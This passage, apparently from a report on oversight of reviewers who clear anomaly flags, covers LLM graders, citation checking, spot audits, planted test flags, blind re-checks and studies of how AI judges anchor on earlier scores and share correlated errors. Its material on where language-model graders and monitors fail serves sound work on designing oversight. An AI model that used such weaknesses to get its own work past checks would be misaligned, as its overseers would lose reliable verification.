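How well a language model grades reasons depends heavily on the question it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations for refused requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. An AI model tells the family only about the assets. This reason is true, but the family would still be refused if it reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied. Three language models graded 2,800 explanations of refusals like this one. When asked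 whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the grades barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked instead whether changing the stated facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

An organisation could borrow this idea for cleared flags, although nobody seems to have tested it there. If the log for valve 4417 also mentioned a cracked seal, the reason "Timer T-88 failed its calibration check" would be true and relevant but leave the seal unexplained. A grader asked only whether the reason is correct will probably pass it. It would be better to give the grader the log as well and ask whether anything in the log would still need attention if every statement in the reason were true. The weak result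 for Qwen3.8-27B is a reason to test any grader first on cases with known answers. Arunkumar V could tell the good graders from the bad one only because the rules were exact enough for a program to compute the right answer.

Other evidence on graders is thinner but suggests similar weaknesses. In Namazov and colleagues' study, the best of three older models agreed only moderately with the legal expert on whether the extracts were sufficient (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison used 30 documents, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which graders often applied their own reading of a criterion instead of following the instructions. A grader instructed to ignore details copied from the flag may therefore still reward them.

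Human graders are not a perfect standard either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while three language models all gave it 5.5 or 6. One model's comments mentioned the missing provision but still called the reasoning acceptable. It would be worth reading such a grader's comments as well as its marks.

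### When specific wording costs nothing

All the checks so far examine the reason itself, and a language model can now write a reason that passes them. Until recently, specific wording was fair evidence that the reviewer had looked into the anomaly. To write that T-88 failed its calibration check on 14 March, a reviewer usually had to open the register, and inventing the details took some effort and nerve. A language model can write the same sentence in a second without anyone opening the register.

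Suppose reviewers open the log for half of all flags. If they write a specific reason 90% of the time when they have opened the log and 10% of the time when they haven't, there is a 90% chance that a reviewer who gave a specific reason opened the log. If a writing tool makes reviewers give specific reasons 80% of the time when they haven't opened the log, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% for all flags.

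Something similar has happened to job applications. In April 2023, the online labour market Freelancer.com gave many of its users a tool that writes a cover letter for a specific job with one click. Cui and colleagues examined more than five million applications from before and after the change. Before the tool, a letter that matched the job description one standard deviation more closely was associated with a 17% higher chance of being hired. The tool made letters match much more closely, and workers sent most of its drafts with little or no editing. After its introduction, the correlation between how closely a letter matched and whether the employer replied fell by 52%.

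The correlation also fell for letters workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters those were. The tool was probably not the only cause of the fall, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier. A reviewer who investigates every flag and writes up the findings by hand may similarly lose credibility once colleagues start generating theirs. However, an employer reads a cover letter to judge the worker, whereas the next layer mainly needs information about the valve from a reason for clearing a flag.

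Employers responded by relying more on workers' records on the platform, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. A review organisation could likewise trust reviewers with a good history more, but this would disadvantage new reviewers, and a reviewer's history is not evidence about valve 4417.

### Citations that a program can open

It is better to check the facts in a reason than to treat specific wording as a sign of effort. The reviewer has to cite the document, entry and value for each fact so that a program can look it up. For valve 4417, the program opens the calibration register, finds T-88 on 14 March and confirms that the result was a failure. It then opens the retest log and confirms a closing time of 4 seconds on 15 March. If the reviewer or a language model made up either event, the program finds no entry and sends the flag back. If both entries are there,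 the evidence for clearing the flag is real, and how long the reviewer spent on the reason no longer matters much.

The program has to open the cited document, not just check that the reason contains a citation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses from seven language models. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the same article reports a 2026 finding by van Dort and Heuss that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so a model can cite a passage for a claim that came from somewhere else.

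Prose is harder to compare automatically than numbers and dates. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to pick out the claims in a justification and an ordinary program to compare them with a list of what the rules and evidence required. People also reviewed a sample of 360 justifications. About 93% of those the method passed were complete, but it also failed about a fifth of the complete ones, so an organisation should send failures to a person instead of rejecting them. The method needs a list of what each kind of decision requires, which is realistic for slow valves but not for anomalies that nobody has seen before.

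Restricting what the writer can cite may prevent some errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a system for drafting rulings on Polish procurement disputes. Its developers noticed that language models tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions, so they made the model build each justification only from provisions and facts already extracted from the case. They report that this reduced the risk of invented reasoning. A form for clearing flags could similarly limit reviewers to choosing from documents that exist for that valve.

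A reviewer can still get a bad reason past a citation check by citing a real document that doesn't justify clearing the flag, such as the record of the workshop repainting valve 4417 in February. Selective citation is harder to spot. If the valve failed two retests and passed a third, a reviewer who cites only the third is making a true statement with a valid reference. The program can guard against this by retrieving every retest since the flag, not just the one cited. It also has to read from records that the reviewer can't edit.

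Some good reasons can't be checked against a document. A technician may have told the reviewer by phone that the stopwatch was started late, and no register will show this. The software should let the reviewer record it as an unverified statement and send it to a person.

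## Spot audits of cleared flags

A program can confirm that valve 4417 passed a retest on 15 March, but a person still has to judge whether that was enough to clear the flag, and nobody has time to do this for all 2,000 cleared flags. In a spot audit, the organisation draws a sample of the clearings after reviewers have written their reasons, and an auditor checks the sample. A small sample will miss most of the bad clearings, so the audit works mainly because reviewers know that somebody might read any of their reasons.

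Auditors can check a clearing in more or less depth. Suppose they sample 100 clearings, each with a 50-word reason, and need five minutes to look up the cited documents or 20 minutes to investigate a flag from the beginning:

| What the auditor opens | What the auditor can test | Time for 100 clearings |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reason | Adequacy | About 20 minutes |
| The reason and the documents it cites | Adequacy, and whether the stated facts are true | About 8 hours |
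| Everything about the flag | The merits as well | About 33 hours |

An auditor who reads only the reasons will accept one that cites a retest that never happened, and would not have discovered that American prescribers failed to order most of the monitoring they promised. A mixed audit is a reasonable compromise. Reading all 100 reasons, looking up the documents for 30 and fully investigating ten would take about six hours.

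### How large the penalty has to be

Consider a reviewer who cares only about saving time, and leave aside the chance that the flag is real. Investigating takes 20 minutes, auditors check 5% of clearings, and they recognise half of the empty reasons they see. Each stock phrase then has a 2.5% chance of getting the reviewer into trouble, so investigating is the cheaper choice only if the penalty is worth more than

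20 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = 800 minutes

That is over 13 hours of work. Sending the flag back for a proper investigation gives the reviewer only 20 minutes of work, one-fortieth of what deterrence requires.

| Clearings audited | Empty reasons that auditors recognise | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 4,000 minutes |
| 5% | 50% | 800 minutes |
| 5% | 90% | 444 minutes |
| 20% | 50% | 200 minutes |
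| 20% | 90% | 111 minutes |

Teaching auditors to recognise boilerplate reduces the necessary penalty as much as a proportional increase in the sample does, and usually costs less. The swap test would probably help.

Two days' work is a harsh penalty for one lazy sentence, and auditors who think so may start to overlook lazy sentences. The organisation could instead respond to a failed audit with a larger check, in which the reviewer redoes their last 50 clearings. That takes 1,000 minutes, which is enough to deter, and it might also reveal a real fault. The doctors in the antibiotic trials changed their prescribing when there was only a chance that colleagues would see their reasons, so many reviewers will need less persuasion than this.

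### What a 5% sample misses

An auditor who spot-checks cleared flags will probably notice a reviewer who habitually writes empty reasons, but will probably miss a single empty reason from an otherwise careful reviewer, even if it clears a flag on a valve that is going to fail.

| Empty reasons written | Chance that auditors sample at least one | Chance that they also recognise one |
|---|---|---|
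| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

The middle column is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* empty reasons, and the last is 1 − 0.975ⁿ.

Even if auditors fully investigate 100 clearings and find that all were correct, up to 3% of all clearings, or 60 of the 2,000, could still be wrong.

Auditors can improve their chances by sampling the most dangerous flags more heavily. If 200 of the 2,000 clearings concern valves whose failure could kill someone, an organisation that can do 100 audits could check 60 of those and 40 of the other 1,800. The chance of sampling a given decisive flag rises from 5% to 30% in the dangerous group. It falls to about 2% in the rest, so the penalty needed to deter a stock phrase there rises from 800 minutes to 1,800.

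The organisation then has to weight each group's failure rate by the group's size. If the auditors find 6 empty reasons among the 60 and 12 among the 40, the raw failure rate is 18%. Scaled up to the full groups, these results imply about 20 empty reasons in the dangerous group and 540 in the other, or 28% of all clearings.

Choosing which decisions to audit by their outcome is riskier than choosing them by the danger involved. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, describe a programme from the early 1980s in which the US Social Security Administration audited judges who were especially inclined to grant disability benefits. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme. Judges could presumably attract less attention by denying more claims, and an organisation that audits only cleared flags creates a similar incentive to escalate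 everything. Such an organisation should therefore also audit a sample of escalated flags to see whether reviewers could easily have cleared them.

### Who audits, and when

According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, good auditors know the work, have their colleagues' respect and are willing to judge independently. These qualities can conflict. An auditor from another department may not know what a normal closing time looks like, while one from the same team may not want to embarrass a friend. An auditor who works for the reviewer is in the worst position to judge independently. Auditors also need protected time, since those with production targets of their own have the same reason to hurry as the people they check.

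Two auditors should occasionally check the same cleared flags independently. If they often disagree about which reasons are empty, reviewers will reasonably regard a failed audit as bad luck.

It is usually better to audit before a clearing takes effect, because the reviewer still remembers the flag and the organisation can correct a mistake before anyone relies on it. But the software should draw the sample only after the reviewer has submitted the reason, or reviewers will save their effort for the flags they know somebody will check. The auditors should also tell reviewers when a reason passes. Otherwise, a reviewer who hears nothing can't tell whether the reason passed or nobody read it.

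### A randomised test on veterans' appeals

The best evidence on spot audits comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Veterans can appeal the department's decisions about their disability benefits to the Board, where a judge decides each case and explains the decision in writing. Denying an appeal is close to clearing a flag, because the judge dismisses a complaint about an earlier decision. However, the judge's explanation has a more motivated reader than most explanations for cleared flags, because the veteran can take a denial to an independent court, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

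The Board set up a quality review programme in 1998. Full-time staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of draft decisions for legal errors. When they found one, they sent the judge a memorandum so that the draft could be corrected before the Board issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the court sent back ("remanded") to the Board for a new decision.

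Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested whether it did. They had data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, and their co-author David Ames had headed the quality review office. The attorneys checked a random selection of drafts, so any later difference between the checked and unchecked decisions should have been due to the check.

Ho and colleagues found no appreciable difference. Veterans appealed both groups of decisions at about the same rate, and the court sent back about the same share of each. The researchers describe their estimates as precise, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the result.

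The comparison tests only whether checking a draft improved that draft. It can't show whether the programme deterred careless work, because judges wrote the checked and unchecked decisions under the same threat of review, and any extra care it prompted would have improved both groups. But the threat can't have deterred much careless work, given how many decisions the court kept sending back.

### The 94% accuracy rate

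For more than a decade, the Board also used the programme's results to tell Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. It reported 94% for 2018. The accuracy rate was the share of checked decisions in which the attorneys had found no error.

Ho and his co-authors distrust the figure because the court judged the same decisions so differently. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account of the study from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Ho and his co-author David Marcus write that the attorneys found defective explanations only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions.

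The Board has a partial defence, because veterans and their lawyers presumably challenge the weak decisions. It has pointed out that veterans leave more than 92% of its decisions unappealed. If they challenge 8% and the court sends back four-fifths of those, only about 6% of all decisions come back, which sounds much like a 94% accuracy rate.

But a bad decision may go unappealed. Some veterans can't afford a lawyer, and those who win have little reason to challenge a badly explained decision. The Board's own attorneys found errors about as often in unchallenged decisions as in decisions overall. The choice of cases also can't explain why the attorneys and the court disagreed so much about the same explanations.

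A stronger defence is that a bad explanation doesn't make the decision wrong. The court reverses only one or two dozen of the Board's decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. It usually sends a case back because the explanation is inadequate, and the veteran may then lose again for better-stated reasons. So most decisions may have been right on the merits. But the attorneys were also supposed to check the explanations, and a reader who saw "94% accurate" would not have guessed that the court found so many inadequate.

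### How the definition of an error narrowed

At first, the Board's attorneys applied a fairly strict standard. They checked whether the judge had addressed every issue, accounted for all the evidence, cited the right law, explained the decision clearly, respected the veteran's procedural rights, and followed the rules of format. A decision failed if it had one fault in any of these six areas.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought that counting formatting errors, such as bad spelling, made the Board look worse than it was. These accounted for about 38% of the errors recorded in 2001. At GAO's request, the Board recalculated that year's accuracy rate without them, and it rose from 87% to 92%. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) recommended counting only errors that would be expected to make the court reverse a decision or send it back,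 and the department agreed.

The advice was sensible, because a misspelt word doesn't harm a veteran and the court offered an outside standard. But Ho explained, on a panel in ACUS's *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs* (2020), that the attorneys gradually moved away from the court's standard because the programme had to both report a performance measure and improve decisions. Each error they recorded might help a veteran but would also lower the figure the Board reported to Congress.

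The lenient standard nearly guaranteed that the checks would have no visible effect. Suppose the attorneys found an error in 6% of drafts, the court would have sent back every one of those drafts on appeal, and the judge corrected them all. The corrected decisions would then have been about as good as the ones that passed the check, and the court sent back three-quarters of those. The checks would have lowered the overall rate of returns by only 6% × 25%, or 1.5 percentage points.

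### What judges had to gain

The Board's judges had little time to correct errors. By 2018, when the Board's output had risen by 62% in a year, each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week. Staff attorneys helped write the decisions, but a judge still had only about an hour and a half for each case, and a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

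Judges could ignore quality review with little consequence. About 90 judges historically decided some 50,000 cases a year, so a 5% sample meant about 28 checks per judge. At the reported error rate, each judge would have received fewer than two critical memoranda a year. In terms of the deterrence formula, the sampling rate was reasonable, but the attorneys recognised few of the faults that mattered to the court, and the penalty was close to zero.

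Ho and Marcus conclude that the programme survived because the accuracy rate satisfied Congress. Ames, who had run it, said that some of the Board's most talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number". These judgments are harsh, but the available records support the main point. The Board used the number prominently, but the checks behind it had no measurable effect on decisions.

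### GAO's return visit

GAO examined the programme again two decades after its first report, when the Board was checking about 300 drafts a month and deciding around 100,000 cases a year. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified to Congress for GAO that attorneys could now record an error only if it was "undebatable". A majority of the unit's attorneys and their chief had to agree before anyone contacted the judge, who could ignore the advice. The Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors before veterans received their decisions.

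An inadequate explanation is seldom an undebatable error, because people can nearly always argue about how much explanation is enough. About three-quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases concerned inadequate explanations. In cases under the newer appeals process, the attorneys doing the audit most often found a different fault, that the judge had needlessly sent a case back to the department. Board officials told GAO that they were not aiming to reduce the number of returned cases, although this had been one of the programme's stated aims in the period that Ho and his co-authors studied.

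One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had also lost the original error counts for 2019 and 2020. When staff reconstructed them from old memoranda and emails, the results did not match the rates the Board had reported.

The Board has since changed some of this. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a page where GAO follows up on its recommendations, describes a written procedure from December 2024 that requires a second official to certify the calculation. The Board now calls the figure a "quality assurance rate", which is less misleading. Judges who receive an error memorandum have ten days to say whether they will correct the error, and the Board reports the share who agree as a "compliance rate".

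Asking for a reply makes a memorandum harder to ignore. But the compliance rate counts judges who only say they will make a correction along with those who have made one, so it could include promises that were never kept, like the prescribers' "will monitor". Finding out would require comparing the final decisions with the drafts.

GAO's page, updated in 2025, still listed two recommendations as open. One was to study why the court returns so many cases, and the Board had hired a consultant for this. The other was to examine whether judges decide similar cases consistently, but the Board had rejected this as a threat to their independence. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would require the Board's annual report to identify the factors behind returned cases, according to Congress Docket's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025).

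### Reviews that did change behaviour

American patent examiners seem to have responded better to having their decisions reviewed. An examiner decides whether to grant a patent, and the patent office's appeal board can overturn the decision. Melissa Wasserman, a law professor on the same panel as Ho, had worked with a colleague to study examiners who granted unusually many or few patents. After the appeal board overturned their decisions, these examiners tended to move towards the typical grant rate in their field.

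The shift was larger when the board overturned a refusal than when it overturned a grant. Wasserman attributes this to how soon examiners learn of their mistakes. A disappointed applicant appeals at once, whereas a competitor may not challenge a wrongful grant for four to eight years. Some of the shift might have happened anyway, since people with extreme rates in one period often have less extreme ones in the next, but this wouldn't obviously explain the difference between refusals and grants.

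These reviews were appeals, not spot audits, and the board chose none of the cases at random. They also differed from the veterans' programme in that the examiner could not simply ignore the result. Even binding reviews don't always work. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had noticed that its appeals body kept returning judges' decisions for much the same reasons, with little effect on how the judges worked.

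The agency later built a tool called "How MI Doing?", which shows each judge which of their decisions came back and why, and links to training on that problem. Curda also mentions "heat maps" that showed whether all the judges made an error or only one did. The same distinction matters in an audit of cleared flags. A manager should talk to a reviewer who is alone in repeatedly writing "isolated reading", but if everyone keeps writing it, the form or the workload is probably at fault.

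New York's order to police officers is still the clearest case in which checking changed behaviour. Supervisors received the narrative for every recorded stop, not just one in 20, and officers believed that a bad narrative could get them into trouble. In the veterans' programme, experts reviewed a random sample, but judges could disregard what they wrote.

### Planting flags with known answers

Ordinary audits are a slow way to find reviewers who clear real anomalies. If one flag in 200 is real, auditors would have to investigate about 2,000 flags to see how reviewers handled ten real ones. An organisation can learn the same thing faster by planting flags whose correct answers it already knows.

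Airports have long used this method. Real bombs almost never turn up in luggage, so a screener could work for years without learning whether they would notice one. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb or another prohibited item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener should report it like a real threat, and can then learn that it was a test. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use it to measure how well their security officers detect threats.

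An operator could do the same with valves, using two kinds of planted flag:

| Planted flag | What the file contains | What a careful reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | A 40-second closing time, a sound timer and no retest | Passes it upward |
| False alarm | A 40-second closing time, a timer that failed calibration and a retest at 4 seconds | Clears it, citing the calibration and the retest |

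The first kind tests decisions and the second tests reasons. A reviewer who clears the false alarm as an "isolated reading" has made the right decision but hasn't shown that they found the evidence for it. They may have found it and not bothered to write it down, so a single case proves little. A reviewer who does this with every false alarm and also clears the real faults is almost certainly not opening the files.

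Planted flags have an advantage over audits in deterring stock phrases, because the organisation is certain to notice when a reviewer clears one. They also make real-looking faults more common. Twenty planted faults among 2,000 flags would triple the number that a reviewer should escalate, from about 10 to 30, and investigating them would take less than seven hours.

Measuring one person's performance reliably takes many tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which reports two studies of airport screening, recommends combining enough results for a statistical analysis. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of planted valve faults and another catches 70%. After ten tests each, the worse reviewer will score at least as well as the better one about one time in five, but after 100 tests each, this will almost never happen.

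The same studies recommend using a large library of test items that represent the threats screeners are supposed to find, and accounting for how difficult each image is. A gun seen from the side in a nearly empty bag is easier to spot than one seen end-on among cables. Likewise, a reviewer who catches every planted 40-second closing time may still miss a valve that has slowed by half a second in each of its last six tests.

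People clearing flags may also recognise which ones were planted as tests. In baggage screening, some test images look artificial, which could undermine the method. To study this, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger gave security officers a simulated screening task with test images from an international airport, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. A planted maintenance log could give itself away through a valve number that doesn't exist or spelling more careful than technicians normally use. It would be safer to reuse real flags from past years whose causes the workshop eventually established, with the dates and numbers changed.

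The software has to remove a planted fault once a reviewer escalates it, so that nobody sends a crew to dig up a sound valve. It should also remove planted faults that reviewers wrongly clear, and keep both kinds out of the totals that the head of safety sees.

Planted cases can be useful even when nobody knows the right answer. In its 2002 report, GAO suggested that the veterans' department write hypothetical claims and give each one to several decision-makers to see how much their answers varied. The department agreed in principle that consistency mattered but responded mainly with training plans. An organisation auditing cleared flags could similarly send the same difficult log to ten reviewers and compare what they write. If five clear it and five escalate it, at least some of them need clearer instructions.

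## Independent re-adjudication

In independent re-adjudication, a second reviewer decides the same flag without seeing the first decision or its reason, so a persuasive but false reason can't sway them. An auditor who reads "Timer T-88 failed its calibration check" before opening the log on valve 4417 may look only for facts that confirm it. The organisation pays for the investigation twice, but it learns whether another competent person would also have cleared the flag.

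For valve 4417, the procedure has four steps:

1. The first reviewer clears the flag and records a reason.
2. The software hides the decision, the reason and the reviewer's name, and puts the flag in a colleague's queue as if it were new.
3. The colleague opens the technician's log, the calibration register and the retest log, then records a decision and a reason.
4. The software compares the two decisions. If both reviewers cleared the flag, it stays cleared. If the colleague would have escalated it, the flag goes to the next layer with both reasons attached.

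If only cleared flags get a second decision, the second reviewer can tell that each one was cleared. To hide the first decision, the software should mix in new flags and flags that the first reviewer escalated. The second reviewer also needs the whole file, not just the documents that the first reviewer chose to cite.

A countersigner reads the first person's conclusion and signs if it seems reasonable, which may take a minute. In the record, this looks similar to independent re-adjudication, because two people have approved the decision. The second signature could mean that a colleague investigated the valve, or only that they found "isolated reading" plausible.

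### Fingerprint examiners who check each other

Forensic laboratories have used both methods, and researchers have measured how well they work. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and decides that the same finger made both (an identification), that different fingers did (an exclusion), or that the evidence is inconclusive. A wrong exclusion resembles wrongly clearing a flag, because the examiner dismisses a real match.

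*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) estimated how many wrong exclusions a second look would catch. Seventy-two examiners judged pairs of prints whose true source the researchers knew. About seven months later, each examiner judged 25 of the same pairs again without knowing they had seen them before. They repeated 68 of 226 wrong exclusions, so rechecking their own work would have caught about 70%. The researchers estimated from different examiners' decisions on the same prints that a blind recheck by a colleague would have caught 81%.

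These examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching prints they compared. If every exclusion had required a second decision that agreed, the rate would have fallen to 2.7% when the same examiner made that decision after a delay, and to 1.7% when a colleague made it blind. The colleague does better partly because some examiners make far more of these errors than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the examiner who made the error. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), which covers 156 examiners, similarly reports that other examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions and none of the wrong identifications.

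In both studies the examiners worked separately, so the figures show what a blind check could achieve. In practice, the second examiner often knows the first one's conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of firearms casework, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner was blind. For example, if examiners who knew the first conclusion disagreed with it in 5% of cases, blind examiners would disagree in about 21%.

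Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional status. They call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the false impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. In a 2023 test of bullet comparison, one examiner reported a false match, and a colleague who checked the conclusion already knowing what it was agreed without further discussion.

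Nobody knew the true answers in the field study, so the extra disagreement doesn't prove that blind examiners were right more often. Controlled experiments also give a less alarming picture of what experts do when they know the first result. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint experts the same six comparisons. Sixteen also received conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally known examiner, 12 received conclusions from an unnamed competent one, and 15 received none. The experts who saw conclusions were more cautious, giving fewer definite answers and making fewer errors than those who saw none. Medical students with no training, by contrast, tended to follow wrong suggestions.

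Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, also found that examiners rarely repeated a colleague's errors. Examiners who checked a colleague's identification confirmed none of 15 wrong ones. Those who also saw an earlier verification confirmed 3 of 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This second group also confirmed a smaller share of correct identifications (73%, against 94%), although the two groups checked different prints. Both groups knew that a colleague had made an identification, so the study didn't test a fully blind check.

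Experts evidently can resist a colleague's wrong conclusion when they know that researchers are testing them. In casework, an examiner who disagrees may have to argue with a senior colleague, and the field study suggests that this matters. Clearing flags is more like casework, so hiding the first decision from the second reviewer is safer. With suitable software, this adds almost no work beyond the second investigation itself.

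### Food inspectors in pairs

Daniel Ho's study of veterans' appeals found no benefit from quality review, but another form of checking he tested did change decisions. *Does Peer Review Work?* reports his 2014 randomised trial with food safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. According to Stanford Law School, half the staff took part in peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague, taking turns to lead inspections and independently scoring health code violations.

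The inspectors disagreed about how to apply the code up to 60% of the time, according to Stanford Lawyer. Peer review led them to cite more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite any, so decisions became more consistent across the staff. Those inspectors resemble reviewers who habitually clear real flags.

Notice & Comment quotes an explanation that inspectors disagreed because they judged the size of risks and read the code differently, which is unsurprising when the federal model code runs to nearly 800 pages. Carelessness does not seem to have been the main cause. One inspector described comparing notes with colleagues as a "wake-up call".

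The inspectors in the trial scored separately but then learned how their colleagues had scored, so the trial tested more than a blind second decision. That comparison may have caused most of the effect, and an organisation could copy it by showing reviewers each other's reasons after both have decided. The results cover one county, and a rise in citations doesn't prove that the extra citations were correct.

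### When two careful reviewers disagree

A disagreement between two reviewers shows that at least one of them would have made the wrong decision, but not that either was careless. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) gives the results:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
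|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If each had picked the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, so they were clearly responding to something in the papers. Yet when one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only half the time. This clearly does not mean that half the acceptances came from reviewers who hadn't read the paper.

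The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that many disagreements concerned borderline papers, and that treating near-misses as agreement reduced the inconsistency to 16%. Agreement was much worse on the top papers. If the conference had accepted only those marked for special presentation, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers and agreed on only three. Real flags are also rare and may be hard to distinguish from cases that are merely odd, so an organisation should expect careful reviewers to disagree about them.

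Some of this variation comes from individual examiners changing their own decisions. For prints from different people, Ulery and colleagues found that examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other. A second examiner reproduced 77% of the exclusions that the first had rated easy or moderate, but only 50% of those rated difficult. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the variation to each examiner's unspoken threshold for how much evidence is enough to reach a conclusion.

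An organisation can distinguish these causes by giving a sample of disputed flags to several more reviewers, and by returning some to the first reviewer months later with the numbers and dates changed:

| What the organisation finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers split too, and the first reviewer sometimes changes their mind | A borderline flag | Send it upward and blame nobody |
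| One reviewer clears more of the hard flags than colleagues do, but agrees with them on easy ones | A different threshold | Clarify the rule |
| One reviewer clears easy flags that almost everyone else escalates, and the system log shows unopened files | Neglect | Talk to the reviewer |

Once the second reviewer has decided, the first reviewer's reason can help explain any disagreement between them, but only if it has some content. For example, if the first reviewer cited a calibration failure and the register confirms it, the two probably weighed real evidence differently.

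A reviewer's dispute rate can be misleading when only a few clearances are re-checked. Suppose second reviewers normally dispute 3% of clearances but dispute 6 of one reviewer's 100. That is twice the normal rate, but a rate at least this high would occur by chance about 8% of the time. In a team of 12 equally careful people, at least one will probably have a rate this high.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

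A second reviewer helps only with flags that the first one gets wrong and the second gets right. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the real flags, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The correlation is 0 if the two reviewers' errors are independent, and 1 if both always miss the same flags. With *m* at 20%, two independent reviewers both miss 4% of real flags. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 4% + 0.5 × 16%, or 12%. The second reviewer then catches only two-fifths of the real flags the first one missed, instead of four-fifths, although each still misses 20% overall.

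Even when the second reviewer can't see the first decision, the two reviewers' errors are correlated whenever something misleads them both. They may have had the same training, or the file may contain a retest that looks sound but used the wrong pressure.

The fingerprint results give a rough estimate of how correlated trained people's errors are. If the examiners' errors had been independent, a second examiner would have repeated about 8.8% of the wrong exclusions. The estimated repeat rate of 19% implies a correlation of about 0.11, which is low enough for a second person to be very useful.

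### Two AI reviewers

Hiding the first decision is easy when the second reviewer is a program, because the organisation controls everything the program reads. It is also worth doing. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge graded a text from 0 to 5 after seeing a randomly chosen score that appeared to come from an earlier judge. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues showing that an earlier score for the same item influences AI judges.

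Correlated errors are a bigger problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

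Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between models' errors by having models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Errors were about as correlated in pairs of models from different providers as in pairs of Google's Gemini models, so using a second model from another company didn't help.

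The closest measurement for AI reviewers built on the same model compares two copies of Qwen, a smaller open-weight model, that differed only in the random seed of their final training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different open-weight models. Two runs of one leading model would presumably share at least as many errors as two leading models from rival companies. Rewording the prompt is unlikely to reduce this overlap. On the main benchmark, judges with the same prompt style were no more correlated than judges with different styles.

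The next table applies these correlations to reviewers who each miss 20% of real flags. It gives only a rough idea of the scale, because the models behind the correlations were judging text and had different error rates.

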